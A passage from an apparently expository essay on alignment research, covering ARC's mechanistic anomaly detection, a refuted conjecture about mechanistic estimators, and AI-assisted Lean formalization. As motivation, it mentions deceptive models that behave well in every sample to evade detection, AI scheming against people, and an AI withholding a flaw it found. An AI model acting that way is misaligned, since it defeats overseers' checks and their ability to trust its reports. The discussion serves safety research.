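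Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture or produced serious evidence for it. Winer could not say even roughly how it would work, and did not think anyone else at ARC could. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold while ARC works on the more basic problem of explaining models' behaviour.

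The phrase "the same reason" is vague because the normal video can be explained at different levels of detail. One explanation is that light from a sparkling stone on the pedestal reaches the camera. This also covers the glass copy, so it would raise no alarm. A much more detailed explanation might include the exact pattern of dust on the diamond. That would exclude the copy, but it would also raise an alarm whenever someone cleaned the diamond. The intended explanation lies somewhere in between, and nobody has a rule for choosing it. The conjecture about circuits avoids this difficulty because any advice that V accepts will do, so there is no need to identify the right explanation.

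Mechanistic anomaly detection is currently ill-posed by the tests for vagueness. It could still be at the stage cryptography was at before semantic security was defined, but researchers have no exact version of it whose failure they would learn from.

### Solving the wrong precise problem

The main danger of an exact definition is that someone can solve the exact problem without resolving the original worry. For an example from cryptography, suppose a bank encrypts "pay £100" by combining each bit with a secret random bit that it never uses again. This meets the definition of semantic security. But in standard text encoding, "1" and "9" differ by a single bit, so a thief who knows where the amount is can flip that bit and turn £100 into £900 without reading the message. Semantic security covers only eavesdropping, so cryptographers needed further definitions for tampering, which the bank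 also cared about.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's attempt to replace the word "mechanistic", which has no exact definition. ARC's matching sampling principle is that, for any computation on a random input, some mechanistic method estimates the average output at least as well as running the computation on random samples. In safety work, the average could be how often a model does something catastrophic. Winer's rough explanation of "mechanistic" is that the method must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A deceptive model could behave well in every sample, so a method that relies on samples could miss the deception.

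Hilton and colleagues hoped to use a purely formal property instead. With t random samples, the expected squared error of an estimate is proportional to 1/t. Adding up the errors for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a total proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, so that the total stays finite. If so, researchers could perhaps have found mechanistic methods by asking AI systems to search for any method with a finite total, without defining "mechanistic".

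They found methods with a finite total for several kinds of problem, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logic puzzle like 3-SAT. After about six months, just before they planned to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a precise form of their main conjecture, and ARC verified it in Lean. The main conjecture is therefore very likely false, though disproving it may require an extra computational hardness assumption. They are confident that the counterexample reflects a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and they are only slightly less optimistic about their wider plans.

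Proving the conjecture would not have been enough either. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from evenly spaced inputs instead of random ones. For a smooth function of one number, their error shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, so the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/t² and the total is finite. But these methods still assume that the function behaves between the chosen points as it does at them, so they are not mechanistic. A search for methods with finite totals could have led to one of these, and the worry about deceptive models would have remained.

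This suggests asking, before working on an exact version of a problem, whether the least helpful solution its wording allows would satisfy the person who raised the original worry. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods are such an unhelpful solution to ARC's search problem, as is the altered payment in the bank example. Melo and colleagues' filter, which makes any AI "aligned" by assuming a perfect judge of its outputs, fails in the same way. The person who raised the worry should also ask what they would do if the exact version turned out to be impossible. If they would only change the wording and carry on, the exact version probably didn't capture what they cared about.

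An exact problem can fail this test and still be useful. Hilton and colleagues sometimes still give AI systems the finite total as a target, because many of the mechanistic methods they have found have a finite total, but they can't treat reaching that target as success.

### What automated mathematics changes

Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on their conjecture. They now regard this as a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, mainly because they think they should have expected AI systems to have a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon. They are now putting more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

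The wider evidence supports them. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *ProofVMM* (2026) lists at 17 million lines of Lean. Six kernels, the small programs that do the checking, accepted the proof, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). A researcher who can state an alignment question exactly now has a reasonable chance of getting an answer quickly.

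Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

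The same difficulty came up with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could determine whether the proof was valid. The hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's formal test was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

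The committee could tell that the test was too weak because physicists already agree on much of what Yang–Mills theory is. Nobody could judge a test for "corrigible" or "mechanistic" as confidently. A committee on corrigibility would first have to decide whether a true but selective remark to the warehouse manager is manipulation, and it couldn't settle that with a proof.

AI provers therefore help in a different way with each kind of obstacle.

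| Diagnosis | What an AI prover could contribute | What people would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed | The consequences of each proposed definition | The definition that captures the original worry |
| Overconstrained | A proof that the requirements conflict | Which requirement to drop or weaken |
| Underdetermined | Two cases with the same data and different right answers | What new data to collect, or what to assume |
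| Intractable or undecidable | A reduction from a known hard problem, or a proof about one particular system | Which restricted version would be good enough |

Provers also make the question about a Jupiter-sized computer more practical, because researchers can try to write their problem in Lean. If they can't, as with mechanistic anomaly detection, the attempt may show them which word is too vague. Succeeding proves less, since the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem is also valid Lean code.

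How much this helps depends on whether alignment divides into precise smaller problems. One commenter on Demski's essay doubts that anyone has split it into even two parts that people could work on separately. If the parts depend on each other, a quick answer to one may address the wrong question once the others change.

### Whether AI can help choose definitions

Choosing a definition takes judgement, but AI systems can help, most easily by rejecting bad candidates. A researcher who learns within a day that a conjecture is false can try many more versions than one who learns it after six months. AI systems can also look for unhelpful solutions, like the seven random tests that ruined an early version of the circuit conjecture.

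They can also check translations. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used one model to turn Lean statements back into literal English and another to look for differences from the original conjecture, such as a missing assumption or a changed conclusion. This can catch a mistake like the one about Fermat, but it only compares a formal statement with an English one. A perfect translation of "the AI does not manipulate anyone" would be as vague as the English.

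Mathematicians who use AI heavily still choose the statements themselves. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), people reviewed each statement separately from its proof and settled ambiguities before the AI systems built on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but point out that formalising a subject by hand often leads people to improve its concepts. A researcher who gives AI the whole task may therefore get a correct proof without finding the better definition.

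AI systems could become much better at this kind of work, but it is hard to train a skill when nobody can check the results. Christiano worries that in the short term, when people most need AI systems' conceptual research, it may remain "slop" that only looks good. People also disagree about whether to pursue this improvement. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) responds to a proposal to make AI better at questions that no experiment or proof can settle. The proposal's supporters accept that this could also make AI systems better at scheming against people, but expect the benefit to safety to be larger. williawa expects the harm to be larger, arguing that current systems are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

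Finding faults in definitions is a more promising task for AI than proposing definitions, because people can check the faults it finds. Someone who can't define "mechanistic" can still see that quasi-Monte Carlo methods don't qualify, just as a bank can object to the £900 without a theory of security. An AI that is good at finding such counterexamples would be useful even if nobody trusted its opinion about which definition was right. A definition could still be wrong if the AI reported no flaw in it, since the AI might have missed one or chosen not to report it.
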